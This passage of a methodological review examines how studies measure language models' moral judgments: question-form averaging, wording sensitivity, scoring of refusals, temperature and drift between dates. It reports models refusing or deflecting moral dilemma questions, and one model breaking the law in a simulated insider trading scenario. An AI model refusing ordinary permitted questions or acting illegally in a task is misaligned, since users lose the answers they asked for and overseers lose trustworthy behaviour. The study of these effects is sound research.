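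Oh and Demberg's changes to the crash prompts also differ in how much they alter the meaning. Rewording an instruction as a question is close to a paraphrase, but asking which case is better "for you" instead of "for autonomous driving" changes the question, because what is better for one person may not be the better policy for cars.

### Averaging over several wordings

One response to this problem is to ask each question in several forms and average the results. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this, along with MoralChoice, the collection from which Lee and colleagues later built their paired dilemmas. MoralChoice has 680 ambiguous scenarios and 687 with an obvious answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian. Each scenario offers two actions.

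The method uses three question templates. In "A/B", the question is "Which of the following would you do?" and the model must answer with a letter. "Repeat" uses the same question, but the model must copy out its chosen action. In "Compare", the question is whether the model prefers one action over the other, and it must answer "yes" or "no". Each template presents the actions in both orders, making six forms.

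For each form z, the action likelihood p_z(a) is the total probability of all replies that express a choice of action a. Researchers usually can't add up every possible reply, so Scherrer and colleagues estimated it by collecting ten replies per form for the ambiguous scenarios and five for the others. If seven out of ten choose a, the estimate is 0.7. The marginal action likelihood is the average over the forms:

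p̄(a) = (1/n) Σ p_z(a), where n is the number of forms.

This average is the model's estimated preference when the form of the question is random. Two further measures show what lies behind it. The first is the average uncertainty within a form (QF-E):

QF-E = (1/n) Σ H(p_z), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H is the entropy of a choice between two actions. It is 0 if the model always picks the same action, about 0.72 for an 80/20 split, and 1 for an even split. (Scherrer and colleagues do not state the base of the logarithm, but they equate a value of 0.7 with roughly an 80/20 split, which implies base 2.)

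The other measure is question-form consistency (QF-C):

QF-C = 1 − (1/n) Σ KL(p_z ‖ p̄).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers to one form and the average. For two actions,

KL(p_z ‖ p̄) = p_z log₂(p_z / p̄) + (1 − p_z) log₂((1 − p_z) / (1 − p̄)).

A QF-C of 1 means that the model chooses each action equally often in every form. The formulas also imply a simple relation:

H(p̄) = QF-E + (1 − QF-C).

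The uncertainty in the averaged answer is therefore the model's uncertainty within each form plus its inconsistency between forms. The table shows this breakdown for three invented models that all average 50%.

| Model | Chooses action a in three forms | Chooses action a in the other three | Average | QF-E | QF-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| K | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
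| L | 85% | 15% | 50% | 0.61 | 0.61 |

J is undecided however the researcher asks the question. K is always certain, but its answer depends on the form of the question. The average alone does not distinguish them, as with counterbalanced orders.

Scherrer and colleagues tested 28 models, and several of the smallest looked uncertain even when the right answer was obvious. OpenAI's small models were fairly certain within each form of a question but changed their answers with the template and the order of the options. The small models from Google and BigScience were similarly uncertain across all forms.

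In the study, a model counts as consistent if its QF-C is above 0.6 and as certain if its QF-E is below 0.7. Model L meets both thresholds, although it strongly favours one action in half the question forms and the other action in the rest. Researchers should therefore also check whether the preferred action changes from one form to another.

The average also depends on which question templates the researcher includes and how the researcher weights them. Scherrer and colleagues weighted theirs equally and note that other weights can lead to different conclusions. Even their templates are not exactly equivalent, because a person might prefer one action and still do the other. Most models were more uncertain with "Compare" than with the other two templates.

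Averaging across versions of a question makes sense when they are paraphrases or differ only in formatting. If the moral question itself changes, the average is hard to interpret. GPT-4o did not give a near-even split between "yes" and "no" with few refusals on any of Himmelreich's four trolley wordings, but its average across them is 57%, which suggests a model divided between saving lives and following a rule.

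### Small edits to everyday dilemmas

Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked it in various ways whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. These contradictions do not by themselves show that the wording changed the answer, because a model can also contradict itself when given the same prompt twice.

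*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) compared the two sources of variation in a larger study, using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were "the asshole". Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in several ways, and four other models then decided who was at fault: the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. These verdicts assign blame, so they don't classify a model as utilitarian or deontological, but they show how much a moral answer can depend on how the conflict is presented.

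The small edits removed a sentence, changed an irrelevant detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant sentence. Two larger rewrites retold the conflict without the forum's vocabulary, one in the first person and one in the third. In a separate test on 100 of the original posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation before the verdict, or moved the instructions into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed. The last row gives the percentage of posts for which three runs of the same prompt did not all produce the same verdict.

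| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small edits | 7.3 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 7.6 |
| Retold without forum vocabulary | 17.2 | 22.8 | 27.0 | 30.2 |
| Explanation before verdict | 21 | 13 | 27 | 30 |
| Instructions in the system prompt | 39 | 11 | 19 | 21 |
| No change, three runs | 3.9 | 6.2 | 13.4 | 9.8 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect of small edits as mostly noise, because the average rate of changed verdicts, 7.5%, lies within the range in the last row. GPT-4.1 is a clear exception, since small edits changed 7.3% of its verdicts while its repeated runs disagreed on only 3.9% of posts. The comparison also understates the effect for the other models. If a model gives a minority verdict 5% of the time, three runs will disagree on about 14% of posts, but one new run will differ from their majority verdict on only about 6%. The effect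 of small edits was measured the second way, so the 7.5% probably includes a modest real effect.

They interpret the larger effect of the retellings as sensitivity to point of view. But the original posts were already in the first person, and the first-person retellings still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person ones. Most of the effect therefore doesn't require a change in point of view. The first-person versions also ended with "Am I at fault?", while the forum asks whether the poster is the asshole. Someone can be partly at fault for a quarrel without being an asshole, so some of the changed verdicts may be reasonable answers to a different question.

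Moving the instructions, a formatting change, affected GPT-4.1 more than any other model, even though GPT-4.1 was the most consistent when the prompt stayed the same. A model can therefore answer consistently across repeated runs of the same prompt and still change its answers when the format changes.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that such changes to the procedure matter more than changes to the story, but the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. The 100 posts were chosen so that each of GPT-4.1's four verdicts appeared equally often. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and these were by far the most stable when the story changed. The smaller set therefore contains a larger share of close calls, which would make verdicts change more often even if the procedure mattered no more than the story.

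### When a changed answer is reasonable

A model that gave the same answer to every version of a dilemma would be ignoring morally relevant facts. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tried to measure how models respond to such facts separately from how they respond to the form of the question. They gave 22 newer models 302 of the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, asking about each scenario ten times in each of Scherrer and colleagues' six question forms. In 19 of the models, the median probability of choosing the rule-breaking action was below 50%.

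Sauter and Schirmer then changed the stories. One version spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, such as "to prevent greater loss of life". Another added vivid details of suffering, such as "terrified screams". A third replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as family. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. They averaged over the same six forms before and after each change, so a preference for a particular template or option order is unlikely to explain the shift.

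The family version changes the moral question. Many people think parents have special duties to their children, while a strict utilitarian would count a stranger's life equally. A model that breaks a rule only to save a relative may therefore choose the same act as a utilitarian for a reason that utilitarianism rejects. In Sauter and Schirmer's survey of 132 people, this version shifted answers the most, by about 12 points. Most of the models responded more strongly to the stated benefit.

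A phrase about preventing greater loss of life is harder to classify. In one of the original scenarios, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that kidnapped them. The reader already knows that the killing would save lives, so the phrase mainly adds emphasis. If it adds nothing else, a model that changes its answer is responding to the wording. But the phrase could also imply that the gang would otherwise kill more people than the hostages, which would give even a committed deontologist something new to consider. Before reporting such a shift as a move toward utilitarianism, a study would need to establish for each scenario whether the phrase added new information or only emphasis.

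## How should refusals and hedged answers be counted?

Rewording a question can also change how often a model answers it. When Himmelreich sent GPT-4o the original trolley wording 100 times, it answered "yes" 14 times, "no" 17 times, and neither 69 times. Of those 69 replies, 21 refused to answer the moral question. Most of the other 48 either hedged, discussing the dilemma without committing to either course, or asked for more detail. When he described the case instead of naming it, every reply gave a clear answer.

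A researcher who wants to report a single utilitarian percentage has to decide what to do with the 69 non-answers.

### The rules in use

Some researchers drop non-answers. Oh and Demberg dropped replies that settled on neither crash case, and Huang recorded refusals but did not score them. Researchers who read a model's preference from the probabilities of its first token may drop refusals without noticing, because they compare only the listed answers and don't see what the model would have written. *My Answer is C* (2024), which used opinion-survey questions, found that these probabilities did not match the written answers and that refusals were a major reason.

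Other researchers count non-answers as not utilitarian. Few say so, but they do this whenever they calculate a "yes" rate over all replies. Himmelreich and Pfeffer et al. both compare models by such rates, though they also report the other categories.

Another approach is to ask again. Samway and colleagues resend the same prompt up to ten times. They say that many apparent refusals were formatting failures, and that most models needed fewer than two attempts on average. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet twelve dilemmas from earlier studies of Iranian bilinguals. When a model replied that, as an AI, it had no moral preferences, they sent a standardized follow-up asking it to choose one of the available options. They concluded that both models alternate between deontological and utilitarian judgments depending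 on the scenario. They say only that refusals happened "occasionally", so a reader can't tell how many recorded choices came from a follow-up.

Researchers can also report non-answers as a separate outcome. In *Can We Trust Them?*, Delaflor, Delgado Solorzano and Toxtli (2025) gave 24 models 70 ethical dilemmas with two options each, and coded a refusal as 0 and the options as 1 and 2. Individual models answered between 27% and 100% of the dilemmas. Scherrer and colleagues report refusals separately from invalid answers. Invalid answers were around 1% for most models on the ambiguous scenarios, while several models, including GPT-3.5, refused noticeably often.

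### One case under every rule

The table applies these rules to GPT-4o's 14 "yes" replies, 17 "no" replies and 69 non-answers.

| Rule | Calculation | Utilitarian answers |
|---|---|---|
| Count non-answers as not utilitarian | 14 / 100 | 14% |
| Drop non-answers | 14 / (14 + 17) | 45% |
| Resend the same prompt until the model chooses | 14 / (14 + 17), on average | 45% |
| Send a follow-up asking for a choice | (14 + "yes" replies to the 69 follow-ups) / 100 | 14% to 83% |
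| Report non-answers separately | None | 14% yes, 17% no, 69% neither |

If every attempt has the same chance of producing each answer, resending the prompt until the model answers gives the same split between answers as dropping non-answers. GPT-4o would need about three attempts on average, and about 2% of cases would still have no answer after ten (0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.02). Samway and colleagues' method of resending fills the gaps in a dataset but doesn't show what the non-answers would have been.

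If GPT-4o always complied with a follow-up request to choose, the result could be anywhere from 14% to 83%. But the new answers would show what GPT-4o chooses when someone insists on a choice, which may differ from what it would have chosen at first.

### Worst-case bounds

Each rule makes an assumption about the missing answers. Let y be the share of "yes" replies, u the share of non-answers, and q the unknown share of non-answers that would have been "yes" if the model had answered. The utilitarian rate is then

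y + uq.

Counting non-answers as not utilitarian assumes that q = 0. Dropping them assumes that q equals the share of "yes" among the answers, which is 14/31, or 0.45, for GPT-4o. A researcher who doesn't want to make either assumption can calculate the utilitarian rate at both extremes, q = 0 and q = 1. These worst-case bounds are 14% and 14% + 69% = 83%.

Statisticians use such bounds when the chance that an answer is missing may depend on the answer itself. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) explains that estimates from the observed answers alone can be severely biased in this case, while bounds with minimal assumptions are valid but may be wide. The width equals the share of non-answers, so collecting more replies would not narrow GPT-4o's 69-point range.

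The bounds can still be narrow enough to rank two models. One model is certain to have the higher rate only if its lower bound is above the other model's upper bound. The table uses Himmelreich's larger run, with 1,000 replies to each original question.

| Case and model | Non-answers counted as not utilitarian | Non-answers dropped | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 30% | 59% | 30% to 79% |
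| Trolley, o3 | 87% | 100% | 87% to 100% |
| Footbridge, o3 | 10% | 22% | 10% to 63% |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 3% | 30% | 3% to 92% |

On the trolley case, o3 ranks above GPT-4o whether the non-answers would have been "yes" or "no". Himmelreich claims that refusals explain GPT-4o's low score on the original wording. They could explain most of the gap between the two models, but not all of it, because GPT-4o also answered "no" in 21% of its replies and o3 never did. The ranking applies only to this wording, and the bounds do not include sampling error. In the run of 100 replies, GPT-4o's upper bound (83%) and o3's lower bound (86%) were too close to establish a difference.

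On the footbridge case, o3 looks more utilitarian than o3-mini if non-answers count as not utilitarian, but less utilitarian if the researcher drops them. The possible range for o3's utilitarian rate lies entirely within o3-mini's, so the ranges don't establish which model is more utilitarian. If the share of non-answers that would have been utilitarian, q, is the same for both models, o3 ranks higher when q is below about 19% and o3-mini ranks higher when q is above it.

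A small overlap is less of a problem. Suppose one model's bounds are 60% and 75% and another's are 40% and 62%. The second model could rank higher only if nearly all its non-answers would have been "yes" and nearly all the first model's would have been "no". A researcher could reasonably assume this isn't the case, state that assumption, and rank the first model higher, but could not do the same for o3 and o3-mini.

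### When dropping non-answers reverses a ranking

Dropping non-answers is safe if they are a random sample of all replies, but it can badly distort the results if a model refuses some dilemmas more often than others. Suppose a researcher asks two invented models, R and S, the lever and push questions 100 times each. R always answers, while S refuses 90 of the 100 push questions.

| Model | Lever: "yes" replies | Push: "yes" replies | All answers pooled | Average of the two dilemmas |
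|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 60% |
| S | 80 of 100 | 1 of 10 | 81 of 110 (74%) | 45% |

Model R gives a higher share of utilitarian answers than model S on both dilemmas, but S ranks higher when the answers are pooled. S refused to answer the push question most of the time, and few answers to that question are utilitarian, so its pooled score comes almost entirely from the lever question. Averaging each model's rates for the two dilemmas corrects the ranking, but S's push rate is still a rough estimate, because it is based on only ten answers.

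Most of the Claude configurations refused some or all of the rating questions about the two veterinary dilemmas, while every GPT configuration answered them all. Huang left both dilemmas out of the main results, which makes the comparison fair but removes the cases where the models behaved most differently.

Refusals can also depend on the form of the question. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), Gemma 2 9B gave no usable answer to 99% of one set of yes-or-no questions but to only 12% of a set of dilemmas with two listed options. Llama 3.1 8B gave no usable answer to 0% of the yes-or-no questions and 17% of the dilemmas, so neither format gives fewer refusals in general.

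Averaging by dilemma doesn't solve this problem, because a change in wording may turn refusals into mostly one kind of answer, as it did in Himmelreich's footbridge results for o3-mini.

| Wording | Yes | No | Refusal | "Yes" after dropping refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 12 | 86 | 14% |
| "No or Yes" | 2 | 46 | 52 | 4% |
| Case described | 71 | 29 | 0 | 71% |

Reversing the options to "No or Yes" reduced refusals by 34 and increased "no" replies by 34. Describing the case removed all 86 refusals, increasing "yes" replies by 69 and "no" replies by 17. A researcher would infer from the first change that the refusals concealed "no" answers, and from the second that most concealed "yes" answers. Perhaps they did not conceal a definite answer. In that case q has no true value, and the bounds show only how much the score depends on the scoring rule.

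Delaflor and colleagues also found that most refusals disappeared after small changes to the dilemma. Their figures imply that 237 of 269 refusals (88%) became answers. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the researchers tested four altered versions of each dilemma and ran every prompt three times. Some of the 269 may also not have been refusals. A small DeepSeek model had the most, 51, but it had no chat training, and such a model may continue the text without choosing an option.

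Researchers can also reduce refusals by making the answer instructions stricter, which *My Answer is C* found generally works. This leaves fewer missing answers, but the stricter instructions may also change which option the model chooses.

### Errors in sorting replies

All these calculations depend on the researcher sorting the replies correctly. This is difficult when GPT-4o opens with an apology and then discusses the dilemma, so Himmelreich sorted his 1,000 trolley replies in two ways. When he counted only short refusals, 13.7% of the replies were refusals and 35.3% were "Other". When he counted every reply containing refusal language, the figures were 43.6% and 5.4%. The difference comes from 299 replies that a researcher could classify either as declining to answer or as engaging with the problem.

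This choice did not affect the rates of "yes" and "no". Himmelreich reviewed the replies in the larger "Other" category and found at most one with a committed answer. The risk of misclassification is greater when a model replies that it can't make the decision for the user but would itself pull the lever. A program that reads only the opening would count this utilitarian answer as a refusal.

Simple text searches cause other errors. A search for "no" matches "there is no easy answer", so Himmelreich excluded such phrases. His search for "can't" failed on o3's replies because o3 used curly apostrophes. This affected 134 records until he corrected for it.

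A judge model can take in more of the context, but it may still score refusals unexpectedly. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) gave confirmed refusals to several automated measures of bias. A small Gemma judge flagged over 98% of them, while a Mistral judge flagged less than 2%. The wider problem is deciding whether a reply commits to anything. When two judge models transcribed free-text decisions in Huang's study, all 159 of their disagreements were about whether the reply had committed to an answer.

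A researcher can calculate how many errors it would take to change a conclusion. *RAW* (2026) does this for a study of how users react to refusals, where a judge may mislabel replies like "I cannot do X, but here is Y". The same calculation works for the footbridge results. If non-answers count as not utilitarian, o3's utilitarian rate is 10.2% and o3-mini's is 3.4%. But 88.5% of o3-mini's replies are non-answers, so the gap disappears if about 8% of them (6.8 / 88.5) are really "yes" answers that the researcher missed. Checking a random sample by hand would show whether an 8% error rate is plausible.

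### Is a refusal moral evidence?

Himmelreich argues that a model's failure to engage is not evidence of its moral stance. GPT-4o answered decisively when he changed the wording, and it often discussed the dilemma after saying it could not answer. Its refusal rate for the same prompt also changed between two dates, which he attributes to changes in OpenAI's systems. He thinks these facts outweigh the objection that refusal may itself reflect moral training.

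Some refusals clearly fit his view. In Pfeffer and colleagues' footbridge data, o1-mini treated the question as a real crisis 28 times and directed the user to mental health resources. It would be strange to count these responses as judgments about whether it is permissible to kill one person to save five.

But his general argument also applies to GPT-4o's "yes" and "no" replies to the original question. The "no" replies also disappeared when he described the trolley case, and the "yes" rate also changed between the two dates. If sensitivity to wording and date means that refusals are not moral evidence, then these replies are not good moral evidence either.

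It is hard to see why a rule against killing would make GPT-4o avoid the lever question, even though a person who won't endorse a killing to save more lives seems to be respecting such a rule. A model can express the rule more directly by answering "no", as GPT-4o did in 96% of its replies to the footbridge question. Many deontologists also permit pulling the lever.

The reasons a model gives for refusing might help classify the refusal, but some models rarely give any. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) studied refusals of requests, not of dilemmas. It found that 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason and 23% gave no reason. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Even an ethical reason may be about what an assistant should say to a user rather than whether the act in the dilemma is wrong.

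A non-answer could also express reasonable uncertainty. People are often undecided about hard cases, and forcing them to choose hides this. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney and compared their choices with those of participants in earlier studies. Unlike the participants, the models rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose to flip a coin. This makes it less likely that models usually refuse because they are undecided, though choosing between two patients differs from deciding whether to kill someone. A coin flip also isn't always a sign of indecision, since a person may firmly believe that a lottery is fairest.

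A model may also object to the two options. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), adding a compromise and a reframed option substantially changed what fifteen models chose. *D2VBench* (2026), a test of everyday dilemmas, examined 100 replies that fitted none of the listed options. In 62% of them, the model passed the decision to an institution, for example by recommending the police or a lawsuit. The other 38% were general moral statements without a clear course of action. Counting all of these replies as deontological would be a mistake, because calling the police may be the option with the best consequences.

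### Evidence that would separate the readings

These readings predict different patterns of refusal, which researchers could test by changing the moral content while keeping the format the same.

| Test | If a safety filter reacts to the topic | If the model follows a rule against killing | If the model is undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is on the side track | Still refuses | Says to pull the lever | Says to pull the lever |
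| "Would it be wrong to push him?" | Still refuses | Says "yes" | Still avoids answering |
| The options include "undecided" | Still refuses | Rejects pushing | Chooses "undecided" |
| The push saves thousands instead of five | Still refuses | Usually still rejects pushing | Becomes more willing to answer |

No single test is decisive, because a filter might react to the word "push" but not "lever", and some deontologists think a rule can be broken when enough lives are at stake. A consistent pattern across several dilemmas would be better evidence.

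Huang's results on the veterinary dilemmas come close to one of these tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every question in the comparison, whether "yes" would have supported the utilitarian course or the rule-following one. A model that objected to only one course should have been willing to reject it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly all 480 requests to rate the courses when reasoning was off or at low effort, but refused none with a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens. The stories were the same, so a fixed moral objection is unlikely to explain the refusals. A filter that depends on the settings fits better.

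A model may also refuse a rating question because of the scale. Huang's rules flagged 121 replies from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but in 118 of them the model discussed the question and declined to express a moral judgment as a number.

Evidence from inside the models is less direct. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that the internal signal for refusing is largely separate from the one for moral judgment in three families of open models. It cautions that this does not show that refusals ignore moral content.

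## What do temperature, repeated sampling and the date of testing change?

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so researchers often send a prompt many times and report the percentage of utilitarian answers. That percentage depends on the temperature setting as well as the model and the prompt, and it can change from one week to the next.

### How temperature changes a percentage

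Before the software draws a token, the model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. The software divides each logit by the temperature, T, and converts the results into probabilities with the softmax function. If "yes" and "no" are the only candidates, with logits a and b, then

p(yes) = exp(a/T) / (exp(a/T) + exp(b/T)).

The odds of "yes" against "no" at temperature T are therefore the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T. Suppose model V gives the utilitarian answer, "yes", 60% of the time at temperature 1, so its odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. At temperature 0.5 the odds are 1.5² = 2.25, which means it answers "yes" 69% of the time. At 0.1 they are 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58, which means 98%. The formula is undefined at temperature 0, so the software takes the token with the highest logit. The table adds a second model, W, with a stronger utilitarian leaning.

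| Temperature | Model V | Model W |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 67% |
| 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 98% | almost 100% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

At temperature 0, V's slight leaning looks like a firm commitment, and the difference between the models disappears. If one researcher tests V at 0.1 and another tests W at 1, V appears more utilitarian (98% against 80%), even though W leans more strongly that way.

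Temperature can't change which answer a model favours on a single two-option question, but it can move an average over several dilemmas from one side of 50% to the other. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives the utilitarian answer 55% of the time on fifteen dilemmas and 5% of the time on five others. Its average is 42.5%, which looks deontological. At temperature 0 it gives the utilitarian answer to all fifteen and none of the five, so its average is 75%. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how often the model gives utilitarian answers, and the second measures the share of dilemmas on which it favours them.

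Refusals may also make the answers depend on temperature. Of the 1,000 trolley replies Himmelreich collected from GPT-4o at the default temperature of 1, 30% answered "yes" and 44% contained refusal language. If most of the refusals began with the same token, as the common opening "I'm sorry" suggests, GPT-4o might never have answered "yes" at temperature 0.

The formula applies only when the model answers immediately. If it reasons first, temperature affects every token of the reasoning, and no simple rule predicts the effect on the final answer. Temperature also differs from the decisiveness parameter that Huang fitted, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 even though every call used temperature 1.

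### What the experiments found

The largest effect of temperature comes from an insider trading scenario in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026), which collected 300 replies per model at each temperature. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3% of replies at temperature 0 and 53.3% at 0.6. Some other models hardly changed, and repeated runs at the same setting differed by 3 to 10 percentage points. The two-option formula could produce DeepSeek's jump only if the options were almost exactly tied. It seems more likely that temperature changed what the model wrote before it acted.

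Temperature can also change how models rank. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) had models judge behaviour acceptable or unacceptable and scored how closely their judgments aligned with people's. Of the ten individual models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score at temperature 0 (0.41) but tied for sixth at temperature 1 (0.29).

Dickerson and colleagues compared temperatures of 0, 1 and 2 in their kidney-allocation study. For most models, the majority choice changed with temperature in the same two cases, one where the patients differed slightly in how much they drank and one where they differed by a single dependent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's majority choice never changed, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's changed in most of the cases about dependents.

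Other studies report much smaller effects of temperature. *EMNLP* (2025), which gave fourteen models the role of an educator, found that temperature had little influence on their measured stage of moral development. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, *Utility Engineering* (2025) found correlations above 0.99 between the preferences it estimated at different temperatures. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a Llama 3.3 model ranked fifteen countries in nearly the same order at every temperature from 0 to 1.

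These last two results don't show that the percentages are stable, because a correlation or a ranking can stay the same while every percentage changes. In the table above, W scores higher than V at every temperature above 0, yet V's score rises from 55% to 98%. A stable ranking gives some support to a researcher's conclusions about which dilemmas a model rates as more acceptable, but it doesn't justify labeling the model by its percentage of utilitarian answers.

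Consistency scores have a similar problem. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how consistent models' moral ratings were across repeated replies. Its robustness score falls quickly as temperature rises and grows without limit as temperature approaches 0, where the replies stop varying. The OpenAI models ranked in the same order at every temperature the study examined, so comparing them at one shared temperature is reasonable. If one model were tested at 0.1 and another at 1, the difference between their scores would mostly reflect the difference in temperature.

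The evidence is thin because none of these studies reports how the percentage of utilitarian answers to sacrificial dilemmas changes with temperature, and some use very few replies. For example, *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) collected one reply per prompt at each of six temperatures and acknowledges that this can't show whether temperature matters.

### Models that don't allow a choice

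Many reasoning models don't let users choose the temperature, so researchers can't always test every model at the same one. Huang left the Claude and GPT models at their default of 1 in the summer of 2026 and notes that the interfaces for reasoning models reject other values. He could set the temperature for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Researchers who run open-weight models on their own computers can set it freely.

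*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) used temperature 0 for Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen, but the providers' defaults for Claude and GPT, because Anthropic does not allow temperature 0 with extended thinking. In each of ten configurations, the study collected three replies to each of 100 scenarios. The yes-or-no verdict varied between replies on at most seven scenarios per configuration, so the difference in temperature settings probably had little effect on how consistent the verdicts were. But three replies are too few to detect an answer that a model gives only occasionally.

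A study that includes these reasoning models can therefore use the same temperature for every model only if it uses the default. Even then, the models' percentages depend partly on how far apart training has pushed their logits, so V and W could both be more likely to choose the same side of every dilemma and still score 60% and 80%.

### Repeats, wordings and dilemmas

Even at a shared temperature, a researcher has to distinguish variation between replies to one prompt from variation between wordings. To do this, Libert and colleagues sent each of five paraphrases 100 times and calculated the variance of the five percentages. They then subtracted p(1 − p)/n, the variance that random sampling alone would produce, where p is the average rate and n is the number of replies per paraphrase.

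Suppose the five paraphrases produce utilitarian rates of 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80%. The variance between them is 0.05, and sampling accounts for 0.5 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.0025. The remaining 0.0475, or 95% of the total, comes from the wording. Sending each paraphrase 1,000 times would reduce the sampling part to 0.00025 but would not change the wording part.

Real differences between paraphrases can be even larger. In simulated workplace dilemmas, Libert and colleagues found gaps of up to 99 percentage points between paraphrases meant to preserve every morally relevant detail. In the median configuration of Huang's acceptability ratings, the version of the question explained 90.2% of the variance, and repeated sampling explained the other 9.8%. When Huang repeated a rating question exactly, all the answers were the same in 40% of the sets of repeats, even at temperature 1.

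Dilemmas differ too, and usually by more than wordings do. If a study uses D dilemmas, W wordings of each and R replies per wording, the variance of its average is

σ_D²/D + σ_W²/(DW) + σ_R²/(DWR),

where σ_D² is the variance between dilemmas, σ_W² the variance between wordings of one dilemma, and σ_R² the variance between replies to one prompt. The last term is the only one that more replies reduce.

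Suppose a model's average over all relevant dilemmas is 60%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between dilemmas and 15 between wordings. Then σ_D² = 0.09, σ_W² = 0.0225, and σ_R² = 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.09 − 0.0225 = 0.1275. Each study in the table makes 1,000 calls.

| Dilemmas | Wordings of each | Replies per wording | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 34 points |
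| 1 | 10 | 100 | 30 points |
| 50 | 1 | 20 | 4.9 points |
| 50 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 points |

A researcher who sends one prompt 1,000 times and gets the same answer 60% of the time would calculate a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or 1.5 points. That figure is correct for the prompt, but the error is 34 points if the researcher treats the result as the model's general tendency. The sample size for generalizing is the number of dilemmas, so a study with one dilemma and 1,000 replies has a sample of one. This is why Huang based his intervals on dilemmas rather than calls.

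The calculation assumes that the dilemmas are a random sample of the kind the researcher wants to describe, though few studies have such a sample. It also assumes that a wording raises the score on some dilemmas and lowers it on others. If a wording pushes every answer the same way, for example by making the model more likely to say "no", adding dilemmas doesn't reduce the error.

### GPT-4o nine days later

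Repeated sampling also relies on the model staying the same. Himmelreich sent GPT-4o the original trolley prompt on March 5, 2026, and again on March 14, with the same dated model version and default settings. The share of utilitarian answers fell from 30% to 14%. The table also includes Pfeffer and colleagues' earlier results with the same version and prompt.

| Date | Replies | Yes | No | Neither | "Yes" among clear answers |
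|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2024 | 1,000 | 41.5% | 30.7% | 27.8% | 57% |
| March 5, 2026 | 1,000 | 30.3% | 20.7% | 49.0% | 59% |
| March 14, 2026 | 100 | 14% | 17% | 69% | 45% |

GPT-4o gave an answer less often in March. If the replies are independent, the 95% interval for the drop runs from about 9 to 24 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The split between "yes" and "no" also moved, from 59% to 45%, but the second figure is based on only 31 clear answers, and this difference could easily be chance.

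Himmelreich found no drift within the first session. When he divided the 1,000 replies into four consecutive groups of 250, the "yes" rate was between 30.0% and 30.4% in all of them. If the replies were independent, the rate would normally vary by about 3 points between groups, so this surprisingly small variation is some reason to be cautious about treating them as independent. Himmelreich doesn't explain why the rates are so close.

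The same model name, prompt and settings produced different answers on two dates. He suggests that OpenAI changed its safety filters or another part of the serving system, the software that handles requests around the model. The rise in non-answers fits a change in filtering, but he has no direct evidence for it. He didn't record the system fingerprint, a code that OpenAI's interface returns to identify the configuration behind each reply.

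The change doesn't undermine his comparison of wordings, because he collected all of those replies on March 14.

### Drift in Claude Sonnet 4.6

Huang's supplement documents a similar case in more detail, comparing Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers in June and August 2026 using 768 matched trials. Anthropic says it doesn't change the weights or configuration of a model under an existing name, although changes to the serving system may cause "minor differences".

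| Measure | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Order effect, reasoning off | −0.176 | −0.091 |
| Yes-no bias, reasoning off | −0.273 | −0.273 |
| Runs with any reasoning, low effort | 59% | 0% |

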